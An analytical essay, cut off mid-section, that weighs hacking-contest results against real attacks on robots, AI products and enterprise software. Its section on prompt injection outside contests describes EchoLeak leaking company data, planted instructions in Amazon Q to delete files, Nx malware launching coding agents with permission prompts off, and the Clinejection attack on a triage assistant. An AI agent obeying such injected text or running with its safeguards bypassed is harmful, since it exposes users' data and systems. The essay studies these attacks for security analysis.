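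The best first-hand report, *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025), describes a separate demonstration in which Qu took control of a Unitree humanoid in front of a journalist. After about a minute, a light on its head turned from blue to red and the robot stopped obeying its controller. It then rushed towards the journalist, swinging its fist. The demonstration supports the claim that Darknavy could take over such a robot and make it attack, but it doesn't confirm the spread to an offline machine.

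GEEKCon offers less assurance than Pwn2Own, where the vendor receives the exploit and can object to a false claim. Darknavy founded and organises GEEKCon, so the "Special Challenge Award" for Qu and Xu went to the organiser's own staff. That doesn't make the attack doubtful, especially after the later talk in Hamburg, but the organiser had an incentive to put on a dramatic show. To its credit, GEEKCon (2025) publishes a notice that it doesn't endorse judging a product's security on a single dimension.

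The settings a robot like this has "as sold" may also depend on the buyer. About 80% of Unitree's four-legged robots went to research, education and consumers in 2024, according to Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer quoted by Qiao. Unitree often shipped them with remote login and low-level motor control switched on, because developers find these useful. Car makers usually turn such functions off before selling a car. An attack that relies on them is a real danger to a family that buys the robot, but a hospital that buys a locked-down version may not face it.

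The mannequin shows that the attackers controlled the robot's movements and that a blow could knock over something of that size. It doesn't show what the blow would do to a person, who might step back or be as small as a toddler. A newer test has the same limit. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that a hacked humanoid stabbed a stand-in for a human hand, a finding presented at the robotics conference IROS in October 2026. Car engineers address this problem by putting sensors in crash-test dummies, and robot researchers could do the same.

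### Cars as a comparison

Cars, like robots, can kill people, and car makers have had longer to get used to hackers. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports 76 zero-days and $1,047,000 in prizes over three days. Contestants attacked real products, and the organisers' log for the final day lists each entry's target, result and any bug collision, which is far more detail than VicOne or GEEKCon provide.

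All 13 entries on the final day worked, but seven were full or partial collisions. That is a high share, but contestants who go last are the most likely to repeat someone else's bug. Nine entries attacked entertainment units made by Alpine, Kenwood or Sony, and four attacked vehicle chargers.

None of these products steers or brakes a car. Someone who controls an entertainment unit could endanger the driver if the car lets that unit send commands to the brakes, but the log records no test of this. Three contestants from the Finnish company Juurin Oy broke into an Alpitronic charger and installed the video game *Doom* on it, which earned them $20,000, the day's largest payment. This proves that they could run their own software on the charger, but not that they could make it deliver a dangerous current.

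So the contest with the best records provides the least direct evidence of physical harm, partly because demonstrating brake failure in front of an audience would be unsafe. The 76 zero-days therefore don't show that there are 76 ways to injure a driver.

### What researchers find without a contest

Much of what the robot events showed was already known from ordinary research. By September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre had found a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Unitree robots. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) explains that Unitree used the same encryption key for this connection in every robot of several models. Anyone who extracted the key from one robot could use it against any of the others within Bluetooth range, then take full control through a second flaw.

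IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the problem affected two humanoid and two four-legged models. The researchers called it "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help. The spread from robot to robot in Shanghai demonstrated a danger researchers had already described.

The study also shows how hard it is to grade a robot's security. Mayoral-Vilches and his co-authors call the G1's protections the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. In comparing the G1 with the industry average, they credit it with having no hardcoded secrets, although one of their main findings is a hardcoded key.

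Unitree has since become quicker to respond. In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published another way to take over a G1 by Bluetooth, without a password. Modern Robotics reports that Unitree fixed the cloud part of the problem in July, released new firmware on 1 September and paid $6,700 in bounties. Laflamme hadn't checked the firmware fix himself. He too called his attack wormable, after testing it on two robots in one room. This shows that the attack can spread, but a warehouse with walls, longer distances and mixed firmware versions would be a much harder test.

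For some robots, privacy is a more obvious concern than physical injury. At DEF CON in 2024, Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke showed that an attacker could hijack Ecovacs home robots over Bluetooth and switch on their cameras and microphones to spy on people.

AI has made such research faster, though perhaps by less than the researchers suggest. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the product names of a robot lawnmower, a window cleaner and a powered exoskeleton (a motorised frame that helps people walk). Guided by human operators, the agent helped find 38 flaws in about seven hours. The researchers write that this would previously have taken months, but they also estimate that experts would need 33 hours for the same three robots. A separate human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. The agent probably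 saved a good deal of time, and the flaws were mostly basic, such as robots that accepted commands from anyone.

The physical dangers in this study are mostly inferred. On the window-cleaning robot, the agent could run motor and movement commands without logging in. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reason that an attacker could switch off the suction while the robot was clinging to a window, but they didn't make one fall. For the exoskeleton, they found a possible error in the app's code that might reverse a motor, but had no working exploit for it.

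*From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), an article from the security company IOActive, describes the same results more strongly. It reports that all 177 of the exoskeleton's commands work without a login from up to 70 metres away. In the study, the researchers counted those commands by reading the app's code, and the 70 metres comes from a data sheet for the Bluetooth module in the window cleaner. The article's author helped with the study, so the article isn't independent confirmation.

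In 2017, IOActive researchers found nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots, including unprotected network services and firmware that the robots didn't verify. The 2026 study found the same classes of flaw, which suggests that new robot companies keep repeating old mistakes. It doesn't show that individual companies failed to improve, because the earlier robots came from firms such as SoftBank and Universal Robots, and the later ones from different makers.

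Vendors have also been inconsistent about fixing flaws. Four of the six vendors that IOActive contacted in 2017 replied, and two promised fixes but never delivered them. In 2026 Hypershell, the maker of the exoskeleton, told the researchers that it wasn't accepting vulnerability reports.

### Why there is no rate of compromise or injury

Calculating how often attackers compromise robots requires counting the attacks and the robots in use over the same period. None of the three events collected either number. Contestants chose a few targets or received puzzles that the organiser had designed to be solved, so their success rate would not be evidence about the robots in people's homes, even if the organisers published it.

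Databases of flaws don't fill the gap. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which hosted VicOne's contest, launched one with VicOne's help. Modern Robotics reports that the database has 255 records about robots, and that 127 of them have a confirmed fix. The group judged that 81 of the flaws, or 32%, could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this was its own analysis and not a count of proven attacks. The percentage is a share of published flaws, so a bug in a laboratory robot with a few dozen owners counts as much as one in a popular vacuum cleaner.

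Ordinary research sometimes gives a better idea of scale, because a flaw in a cloud service can reveal how many machines it exposes. The lawnmower maker's server listed 267 connected mowers, and all of them would have accepted the researchers' commands. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes a researcher who found that apparently every active robot from one company could be taken over. The Shark researcher saw about 674,000 vacuums send a reply associated with the vulnerable feature.

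These numbers count robots an attacker could have reached, but possibly nobody tried. Modern Robotics notes that there is no public evidence of criminals using the Shark flaw. The mower study comes closest to evidence of an intruder. An outside computer had stayed connected to the maker's server for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't establish who was using the computer.

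Injuries are easier to find, but the known cases are accidents. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) records an injury caused by a malfunction while the robot was imitating movements. Qiao mentions a foot injury from an out-of-control robot and a four-legged robot that ran into children at a Beijing trade show. IOActive cites the death of a worker in Alabama when an industrial robot restarted. These cases are better evidence that robots can hurt people than tests on mannequins are. But their frequency is a poor guide to the danger from hackers, because an attacker can wait until someone is near the robot, whereas a malfunction can occur when nobody is there.

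## Do contest findings match the attacks that happen in the world?

Some contest findings match real attacks. In July 2025, three hacking groups attacked organisations around the world using flaws that someone had demonstrated at a contest in Berlin two months earlier. But well-documented cases like this are rare, and none of the confirmed cases appears to involve an AI product.

The expected harm from a flaw is roughly P(exploitable) × P(attacked, if exploitable) × damage. A win at Pwn2Own puts the first factor close to 1 for the version attacked, but gives little evidence about the other two. A flaw with a 1% chance of causing $10 million in damage has the same expected harm as one with a 50% chance of causing $200,000, and a contest would record both as wins.

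### From the stage in Berlin to ToolShell

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for storing and sharing an organisation's documents. In a statement carried by Upgrade Magazine (2025), the Vietnamese company Viettel Cyber Security says its researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa broke into SharePoint at Pwn2Own Berlin. He combined a flaw that let him skip the login with one that made the server run his code. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) describes attacks using the same two flaws, which became known as ToolShell.

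The organisers' advisories, including Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Microsoft SharePoint ToolPane Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), list the report and repair dates. The trade publication SecurityWeek covered the days that followed. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed the attacks in *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event | Source |
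|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Khoa breaks SharePoint and earns $100,000 | Upgrade Magazine |
| 29 May | Organisers formally report both flaws to Microsoft | Zero Day Initiative |
| 7 July | Earliest attempted attacks, by Microsoft's analysis | Microsoft |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases fixes | Zero Day Initiative |
| A few days later | Other researchers reproduce the attack | SecurityWeek |
| 18 July | Widespread attacks begin, some with ransomware | SecurityWeek, Microsoft |
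| 19 July | Microsoft warns of active attacks | Microsoft |
| 20 July | US government issues an alert | CISA |

The contest is firmly linked to the attacks, because Microsoft names the same two flaws that the organisers credit to Viettel. It is much less clear how the attackers learned of them. If Microsoft is right about 7 July, somebody had a working method before there was a fix to learn it from. But that date is an inference, and SecurityWeek noted at the time that accounts differed on which flaws the attackers had used.

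According to one theory reported in The Record's *Three hacking groups, two vulnerabilities and all eyes on China*, the details leaked from a programme through which Microsoft tells security companies about flaws shortly before it releases fixes. Some of those companies are Chinese, and Chinese law requires them to report new flaws to the state. All three groups were based in China. Nobody has publicly confirmed a leak, although Microsoft later restricted several Chinese organisations' access to the programme.

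The attackers may also have found the flaws themselves. A Sophos researcher told The Record that the group behind the ransomware had been breaking into SharePoint through other flaws since at least April.

The larger wave of attacks in mid-July is easier to explain, because by then anyone could study the fix and other researchers had shown that the attack could be reproduced. The attackers also found a way around the fix, so Microsoft issued a second one less than two weeks after the first.

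A demonstration on stage can't predict how many organisations attackers will compromise, how much damage they will do, or whether a fix will fully protect the victims. The security company Eye Security gave The Hacker News (2025) an early count of at least 54 compromised organisations, including banks and universities. The Record later put the total at 400 or more. Damage varied a good deal between victims. According to Sophos, the ransomware group broke into more networks than it had people to exploit, so not every break-in ended in ransomware. Some victims were still exposed after they installed the fix, because the attackers had stolen cryptographic keys that could let them back in.

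Exchange, Microsoft's email server, had a similar history in 2021. Orange Tsai of the Taiwanese company DEVCORE broke it at Pwn2Own that April, using a chain of flaws now known as ProxyShell. Microsoft released fixes in April and May. Tsai explained the chain at the Black Hat conference in early August, other researchers published a way to reproduce it, and on 21 August CISA warned that attackers were exploiting it. Most of the damage was avoidable in this case, since the fixes were about three months old. (ProxyLogon, an earlier wave of attacks on Exchange that The Record compares with ToolShell, is a different case and didn't come from a contest.)

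Trend Micro reports that DEVCORE hacked both products again in Berlin in May 2026, even after those flaws were fixed. Tsai exploited Exchange, and a colleague exploited SharePoint.

### Has anyone exploited an AI flaw from Pwn2Own?

Criminals attack the kinds of AI product that appear at Pwn2Own. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that tracks evidence of exploitation, counts 28 flaws in AI products for which such evidence first appeared in the first half of 2026. Attackers who exploited one of these products, Langflow, stole credentials and installed cryptocurrency-mining software. The longer version, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), also lists LiteLLM and Ollama, both of which contestants hacked at Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026. But neither version links an exploited flaw to a contest entry.

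LiteLLM is the best-documented case, and the evidence suggests that the flaw attackers used was found outside the contest. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a flaw that let strangers connect to LiteLLM without a valid key. Shriki's employer, the security company Wiz, found the flaw in its own research and then saw attackers use it against decoy servers. CISA has added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

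The flaw that attackers used was in the component that connects models to outside tools. A contestant's blog post, *How I Got the RCE and Lost the Slot* (2026), quotes the organisers' scope for LiteLLM in Berlin, which excluded that component, so the contest offered no prize for finding the flaw.

Attackers could still have exploited a flaw found in a contest without anyone linking the attack to the contest. Organisers withhold technical details while the flaw is being repaired, and an incident report may describe the damage without identifying the flaw.

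### How often do attackers use a known flaw?

Garrity found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws published in that period. The two counts cover different sets of flaws, so the percentage is not the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw, though people often read it that way. Nearly 30% of the 495 had been public for more than a year, and many flaws published in 2026 won't be exploited until later, if at all. A separate VulnCheck report (2026) found that attackers exploited barely 1% of the flaws disclosed in 2025.

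The ratio has fallen from 2.7% in late 2023, even though the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% compared with the previous six months. It fell only because the number of published flaws rose by 45%. Defenders have more dangerous flaws to deal with and many more harmless ones to sort through first.

These figures also exclude any exploitation that nobody noticed or reported. VulnCheck's decoy systems recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. A rate calculated from CISA's list alone would be much lower.

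Contest flaws differ from the average published flaw in ways that make attackers more likely to exploit them in some respects and less likely in others. Each has a working exploit and is usually in a widely used product, which makes it more attractive to attackers than an obscure bug that may not be exploitable. But the vendor hears about it before the public does and has time to fix it.

At the 1.4% ratio, fewer than one of the 28 zero-days from Berlin in 2025 would have been exploited, but attackers used at least two, or 7%. That 7% isn't a fair estimate for contests in general, since this section discusses Berlin because of ToolShell. VulnCheck doesn't report a separate figure for contest flaws, but a researcher could calculate one by matching several years of Zero Day Initiative advisories marked "(Pwn2Own)" against the lists of exploited flaws.

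### The steps that contests leave out

Attackers often don't need an exploit. Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM servers on the public internet and found that 9.6% accepted a well-known default key or asked for no key. A beginner could have entered these servers, about 295 in total. In Berlin, the organisers set a proper key and gave contestants an ordinary user account, so the contest tested whether a user could take over the server. That is worth testing, but it doesn't matter much for a server that anyone can already enter. Trend Micro notes that many installations of the Chroma database are open to strangers in the same way.

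Attackers can also target the people who make the software. On 21 October 2026, a malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on the official download sites. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces it to an internal key committed to a public code repository in May, which led to the theft of three access tokens. According to Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, the hackers used stolen tokens to submit and approve the malicious packages.

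Contestants in Ireland hacked LiteLLM that same month by combining two flaws in its code. Fixing every flaw in the code would not have stopped the attack that used stolen tokens, because the attackers replaced the code itself.

Much of this gap comes from how contests choose what to test. Organisers pick well-known products, and Trend Micro says the rules reward novelty and complexity. Criminals get no reward for either, so a password from an old leak is the better method if it works. Contest rules also exclude attacks that depend on unusual settings. *Race Against The Patch* (2026), an account by the Singapore security company STAR Labs of preparing for Berlin, describes attacks that worked without an account but relied on settings that were off by default, so the team had to drop them. A company that had switched those settings on would still have been vulnerable.

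The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 shows how much can happen outside a contest's limits. Hackers took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, November 2026). Binance's own investigation, reported by Futurism the same month, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

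A contest could have tested the AI tool, but only from the point where an attacker's input reached it. The job interviews came before that point, and moving the money came after it. No contest pays someone to befriend an employee for several months, and it would be hard to do so ethically. Even as one step among several, the AI step may have been essential to the attack. Testing that step alone would have shown that the tool could be hijacked, but not that anyone was in a position to do it.

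### Prompt injection outside contests

Contests have recorded many thousands of successful prompt injections, but far fewer uses by criminals are publicly documented. Some of the best-known cases outside contests are demonstrations. In June 2025, for example, the security company Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let one email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. Microsoft fixed it and said that no customers had been affected.

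In real attacks, instructions to a model have usually been one step of several. In July 2025, someone inserted instructions into the Amazon Q coding assistant for the agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. The attacker got in through a badly configured code repository, not through the model. Amazon said in a security bulletin that a syntax error had stopped the code from running.

A month later, malicious versions of a programming tool called Nx searched victims' computers for AI coding agents and used those agents to look for files likely to contain secrets. The malware started the agents with their permission prompts switched off. Pwn2Own excludes attacks that need this mode because a user has to choose it, but malware already running on the machine could turn it on without the user.

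The case closest to a contest scenario happened in February 2026. The researcher Adnan Khan published *Clinejection*, which showed that text in a bug report's title could manipulate an AI assistant that sorted reports for the coding agent Cline. An attacker could then reach the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Eight days later, somebody used a stolen credential to publish a version that installed another program on users' computers. Khan reported that an unknown attacker had found his test and used it against the real project.

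These incidents confirm that attackers will give instructions to other people's AI agents when it suits them, but they don't show how often this happens. VulnCheck counts flaws with catalogue numbers, and a model's tendency to obey a stranger's email may never receive one. Victims may also not notice an attack, because a criminal would want to keep it hidden, as contestants had to do in Gray Swan's later contest. A short list of known incidents is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

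A company can't estimate its own risk from contest success rates, because contest attackers already know the agent's tools and task. It would need to know how much untrusted material its agents read and how often that material contains instructions aimed at them, both of which it could measure from its logs.

### Would someone else have found the same flaw?

Finding and repairing a flaw reduces harm only if an attacker would otherwise have used it. That depends partly on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery. A secret flaw may stay harmless for years if rediscovery is rare, but it is dangerous to leave unrepaired if rediscovery is common.

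Two studies from 2017 give quite different estimates of how often separate people find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, written for the research organisation RAND, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private source. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and concluded that 15% to 20% had at least two independent finders within a year.

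The difference comes largely from the data each study used. The exploits in RAND's collection belonged to people who wanted them to stay secret and had reason to prefer flaws that others were unlikely to find. If a rival found the same flaw and also kept quiet, RAND couldn't count the rediscovery. Both effects lower RAND's rate. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to vendors about popular products that many researchers were searching at the same time, which raises their rate. Neither study observed criminals directly. Out of 100 repaired flaws, RAND's figure suggests that about six would have become known to somebody else within a year, while the figure from Herr and colleagues suggests 15 to 20.

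The collision rate in contests looks higher still. In Berlin in 2026, nine of the 23 working entries against AI products (39%) were full or partial collisions. But some of those involved bugs the vendor already knew about, and the contestants were all attacking the same few products to the same deadline. The percentage reflects how crowded the contest was, not how likely a criminal was to find any particular flaw.

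The preparations for Berlin show rediscovery more clearly as it happens. The contestant who wrote the blog post had a working attack on LiteLLM on 25 March and submitted it on 1 April. On 20 April, an independent researcher published one of the three flaws the attack used. STAR Labs describes finding the same flaw, so at least three parties had found it that spring. Both contestants also found a way for an ordinary user to become an administrator.

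STAR Labs built four successive attacks on LiteLLM. Each of the last three worked for four to nine days before the developers fixed a flaw it needed, while the exploits in the RAND collection lasted almost seven years on average. LiteLLM is young and changes constantly, so its flaws may disappear quickly even when nobody reports them. AI may also be making rediscovery more common. STAR Labs found several of the flaws by asking Claude to search the code, and other teams that ask similar models similar questions will presumably find some of the same ones. Criminals can search this way too, which makes fixing flaws early more valuable than the older studies suggest.

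### Do repairs reach users before attackers do?

Pwn2Own's organisers argue that the contest protects people by getting flaws fixed before criminals find them. The SharePoint case supports part of this argument, since Microsoft released its first fixes 40 days after the formal report, within the 90 days allowed.

A contest can also lead to repairs before it begins. STAR Labs thought LiteLLM's run of fixes in April and May looked like preparation for Berlin. That may be right, but the developers may also have been responding to a March attack on their published packages and to reports from other researchers. Some flaws found for the contest were never demonstrated there. The blogging contestant withdrew an entry against NVIDIA's Dynamo after the organisers ruled its methods out of scope, and he couldn't travel to present his LiteLLM entry because his visa didn't arrive in time. He still reported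 the Dynamo findings and his remaining LiteLLM flaws to the developers.

The main danger is that attackers can learn from a fix where to look. A STAR Labs team, working within contest rules, found one flaw while studying the repair of an earlier one. It found another because the developers had blocked a dangerous kind of input in one part of the program but not in a second part that handled it the same way. A criminal could read the same public changes.

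A fix can also take time to reach the version people use. Before the contest, LiteLLM's developers had repaired the flaw behind STAR Labs' last attack, but the version installed in Berlin didn't include the repair. STAR Labs then adapted its attack to that version and published an account of all its methods. Developers learn a lot from such accounts, but attackers can also use them against servers whose owners haven't updated.

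Attackers may also speed up when they expect a fix. Sveva Vittoria Scenarelli, an analyst at Recorded Future, told The Record that a group quietly using a flaw against a few valuable targets may start attacking as many as it can while the flaw still works. Fixing a flaw can therefore increase the number of attacks for a few weeks, even if it lowers the total over several years.

Protection is uneven until vendors fix the flaws. By 19 May 2026, three days after the Berlin contest ended, Trend Micro had released nine network filters to its customers, four of them for LiteLLM. Everyone else had to wait for the vendors. Even Trend Micro's customers couldn't rely on filters for every target, because attacks on some AI products are hard to recognise in network traffic. Trend Micro recommends monitoring the computer itself for those products.

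Whether a contest reduces harm overall depends on two probabilities and the damage that goes with each. Let r be the chance that attackers would have found a flaw on their own, and L the damage they would do while no fix existed. Let g be the chance that the contest, the fix or a later demonstration leads attackers to the flaw, and S the damage they then do to people who haven't updated. Disclosure helps if r × L is greater than g × S. Suppose r is 5.7%, which is RAND's figure, used here for lack of a better estimate. If L is ten times S, disclosure helps as long as g is below 57%. If L and S are equal, g has to be below 5.7%.

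Nobody knows whether the ToolShell attackers found the flaws themselves or learned of them through a leak between the contest and the fix, so it is unclear whether the contest helped or harmed security in that case. If they found the flaws themselves, the contest gave Microsoft several weeks' warning of an attack that was coming anyway, but if the details leaked, the disclosure process helped cause the attacks. Most contest flaws never appear in any known attack, though, and fixing those removes a working method of attack with little downside. Contests therefore probably reduce risk overall, provided that vendors fix the underlying mistake thoroughly and users receive the fix quickly.

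Products that the vendor runs itself meet that last condition more easily. ToolShell affected SharePoint servers that customers ran on their own premises, but not the version hosted by Microsoft. Users often run LiteLLM, Ollama and Chroma themselves too, and each is then responsible for installing the fix.

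## If nobody breaks a system, how secure is it, and for how long?

A system that survives a contest may be secure, or it may have faced too few capable attackers. The Zero Day Initiative (2026) recorded that Oracle's Autonomous AI Database survived Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, when its only attacker ran out of time. Childs scheduled a team from VinSOC to attack it in Ireland in October. Muncaster reports that the team broke it, as does Antipov, citing the organisers' results.

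Trend Micro gives the May prize as $40,000, the same as in October, so a larger prize doesn't explain the change. The second team may have been better, or luckier. Oracle may also have released an update over the summer that introduced some of the five flaws the team used. If the flaws were older than that, the database was just as breakable when it survived in May.

A failed attempt is often better evidence about the exploit than about the target. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) lists eight failures. Five were against products that other teams broke at the same event: Codex, SharePoint, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, Red Hat's version of Linux, and VMware ESX, which runs many virtual computers on one machine. The other three were against Oracle and the web browsers Safari and Firefox.

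Something similar happened in Ireland, where Antipov reports that the first team to try for the $300,000 prize for a remote attack on Google's Pixel 10 phone ran out of time. By the end of the contest, Pixel 10 exploits had earned $560,000, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*. Somebody almost certainly broke the phone remotely, because the top prize for attacking it through its USB port was only $75,000, and it would have taken at least eight of those to reach that total.

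Kaur's calculation for successful attacks also works for failed ones. Suppose a breakable product survives a contest 80% of the time because few people prepare for the event. Survival then multiplies the odds that the product is breakable by 0.8, so someone who was 90% sure it was breakable should still be about 88% sure. If strong teams had prepared so thoroughly that a breakable product would survive only 5% of the time, their confidence should fall to about 31%. Organizers rarely publish enough about the attackers to show which case applies.

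### Why a prize goes unclaimed

Some targets attract no entries. Contestants in Berlin did not attempt three of the 13 AI targets. Childs writes that the 2025 contest in Ireland began accepting attacks through a phone's USB port but received no entries for them. A year later, a researcher from the South Korean university KAIST signed up to attack the Pixel 10 that way.

A contestant can also withdraw. In October 2025 the organisers offered $1 million for a "zero-click" attack on WhatsApp, which takes over a phone without its owner doing anything. A researcher known as Eugene, of Team Z3, was due to demonstrate one. SecurityWeek's *Pwn2Own WhatsApp Hacker Says Exploit Privately Disclosed to Meta* (2025) reports that the organisers first cited delayed flights, then said the team didn't think its research was ready to show. WhatsApp said the team had no viable exploit and had reported only low-risk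 bugs. Eugene said a confidentiality agreement prevented him from sharing details.

Outsiders can't tell from this whether a working attack existed. WhatsApp had an obvious reason to play down the findings, though its explanation is consistent with the second one the organisers gave. Even though nobody had claimed the $1 million, Childs wrote, "We know the bugs are out there," when he announced WhatsApp's return as a target in July 2026. But the Zero Day Initiative had cut the top prize to $300,000, so if nobody claimed it, that would be weaker evidence of security than the unclaimed $1 million.

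*Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (Childs, 2025), the log of the 2025 contest, records withdrawals and failures separately, but the rules can make that distinction unreliable. Under the 2026 rules, a contestant who withdraws after the contest has started loses half the attempt's points. The rules list no such penalty for failing. A team whose exploit has stopped working may therefore make the attempt anyway, and it will be logged as a failure.

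Another possibility is that somebody has an exploit but can sell it for more elsewhere. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2024), in *Price of zero-day exploits rises as companies harden products against hackers*, reported that the exploit buyer Crowdfense was offering $3 million to $5 million for attacks on WhatsApp or iMessage. That is at least ten times the 2026 prize. The two amounts aren't strictly comparable, because a private buyer may want a more finished tool and expect the seller to keep it secret.

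The same may be true of Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual computers. A small blog, anintent (2026), reports that nobody attempted the $250,000 Hyper-V prize in Berlin and that private buyers pay more. The blog is a weak source, but its first claim fits SecurityWeek's account, in which the largest payment for a single attack in Berlin was $200,000 and Hyper-V isn't among the eight failures.

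Frequent updates can also keep a prize unclaimed, either by discouraging contestants, as Trend Micro suggested for Ollama, or by breaking a finished exploit shortly before the contest. They can do this without improving the product's design. They protect against an attacker who needs weeks to prepare, but not against one who can adapt in an afternoon.

### Who was allowed to try?

The organisers of the Berlin contest turned away some people who had exploits. According to Security Point Break (2026), they received close to 100 entries in the last 72 hours before registration closed, more than they could fit into three days of live attempts. One researcher they turned away, who goes by ggwhyp, said he had a complete attack on Firefox, but the official log shows only a failed attempt on the browser.

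Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) reports that the contest ran out of room for the first time in 19 years, and that rejected researchers publicly disclosed exploits for Firefox, NVIDIA products and AI platforms. But ggwhyp, at least, said publicly only that he had an exploit and had reported the flaw to Firefox's maker, Mozilla. His statement did not include the exploit itself.

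For the wider claim, SecurityWeek relies on another outlet, International Cyber Digest, which reported that some researchers who couldn't register went to the vendors and that others began publishing their exploits. The claim is plausible, since a researcher with no prize to lose has less reason to wait. But SecurityWeek's account is second-hand, and it doesn't establish how many exploits appeared or whether they worked.

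The organisers responded by capping the October contest at 80 entries, with at most five from any contestant and one registration per company. They also introduced the $15,000 earnings rule, with its ten places for newcomers. Childs presents these rules as a way to make the contest fair after the last-minute rush in Berlin.

The cap probably excluded nobody, since Childs put the final number of entries at "more than 60". The earnings rule may have mattered more, because a team that had never sold a flaw to this buyer needed one of the ten discretionary places, however good its exploit was. The rule is a sensible way to filter out entries that don't work, but it also means an unbroken product has been tested mainly by people the organiser already knew.

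### Can a prize measure security?

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), Stuart Schechter, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed measuring a system's strength by the price at which someone will sell a new way to break it. In the kind of market he envisioned, a company offers a small reward and raises it until someone accepts.

If someone sells a way to break a system for $40,000, the cost of breaking it is at most $40,000, because at least one person was willing to do it for that. When nobody accepts an offer of $40,000, this suggests the cost isn't much lower, since anyone who could break the system much more cheaply would have taken the money.

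The lower limit applies only if a successful seller is sure of being paid, and a Pwn2Own contestant isn't. Suppose a team thinks it has a 25% chance of finding an exploit and, if it finds one, a 50% chance of getting a place, avoiding a collision and winning the full prize. Ignoring smaller payments, the expected reward is $40,000 × 0.25 × 0.5, or $5,000, so a search that would take $6,000 worth of time isn't worthwhile. The unclaimed $40,000 suggests only that no eligible team thought a search costing less than about $5,000 was worth trying.

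The upper limit is also rough, because contestants can gain more than prize money. The overall winner in Ireland received reward points that the organisers valued at $25,000, and a win on stage is good publicity for a security company. Some teams may spend more on an exploit than they expect to earn from it. A criminal doesn't benefit from publicity, but may get far more than $40,000 from a victim.

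An unclaimed prize is good evidence of security only if the offer stays open for months, on a fixed version of the product, to anyone who can legally take part. The prize also has to exceed what private buyers pay, and the organiser has to pay for every distinct flaw so that an unlucky place in the draw doesn't reduce anyone's winnings. Somebody also has to record who tried and for how long, because otherwise there is no way to tell whether nobody could win the prize or nobody noticed it. Bug bounties stay open longer than contests, but the product usually changes during that time.

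### How much does a run of failures prove?

When an organiser does record failures, we can calculate an upper limit on the success rate. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Any higher success rate would have produced at least one success in n attempts more than 95% of the time.

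For large n, the upper limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* After 300 failed attempts in a row, the upper limit is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 failed attempts in a row.

The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for a single failure, like Oracle's in May, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95%, so one failed entry is compatible with a 95% chance that the next team will succeed. The contestant's three tries on stage add little evidence, because he was running the same exploit each time.

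The rule assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one result doesn't affect the next. This is roughly true when a fixed attack is run many times against an unchanged model, but not when people are trying to break a system, because they drop what fails, build on what nearly worked and copy each other.

In Gray Swan's later contest, a few models began to fail more often only after thousands of attempts. In an extreme case, suppose nobody succeeds in 4,000 attempts, and then someone discovers a method that works one time in ten. Before the discovery, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 0.075% on the success rate. Afterwards, the true rate is more than a hundred times higher than that limit. The calculation was correct for the attacks people had thought of so far, but a defender also has to worry about attacks nobody has thought of yet.

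### Two tests of defences

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check a language model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of what is allowed and what isn't.

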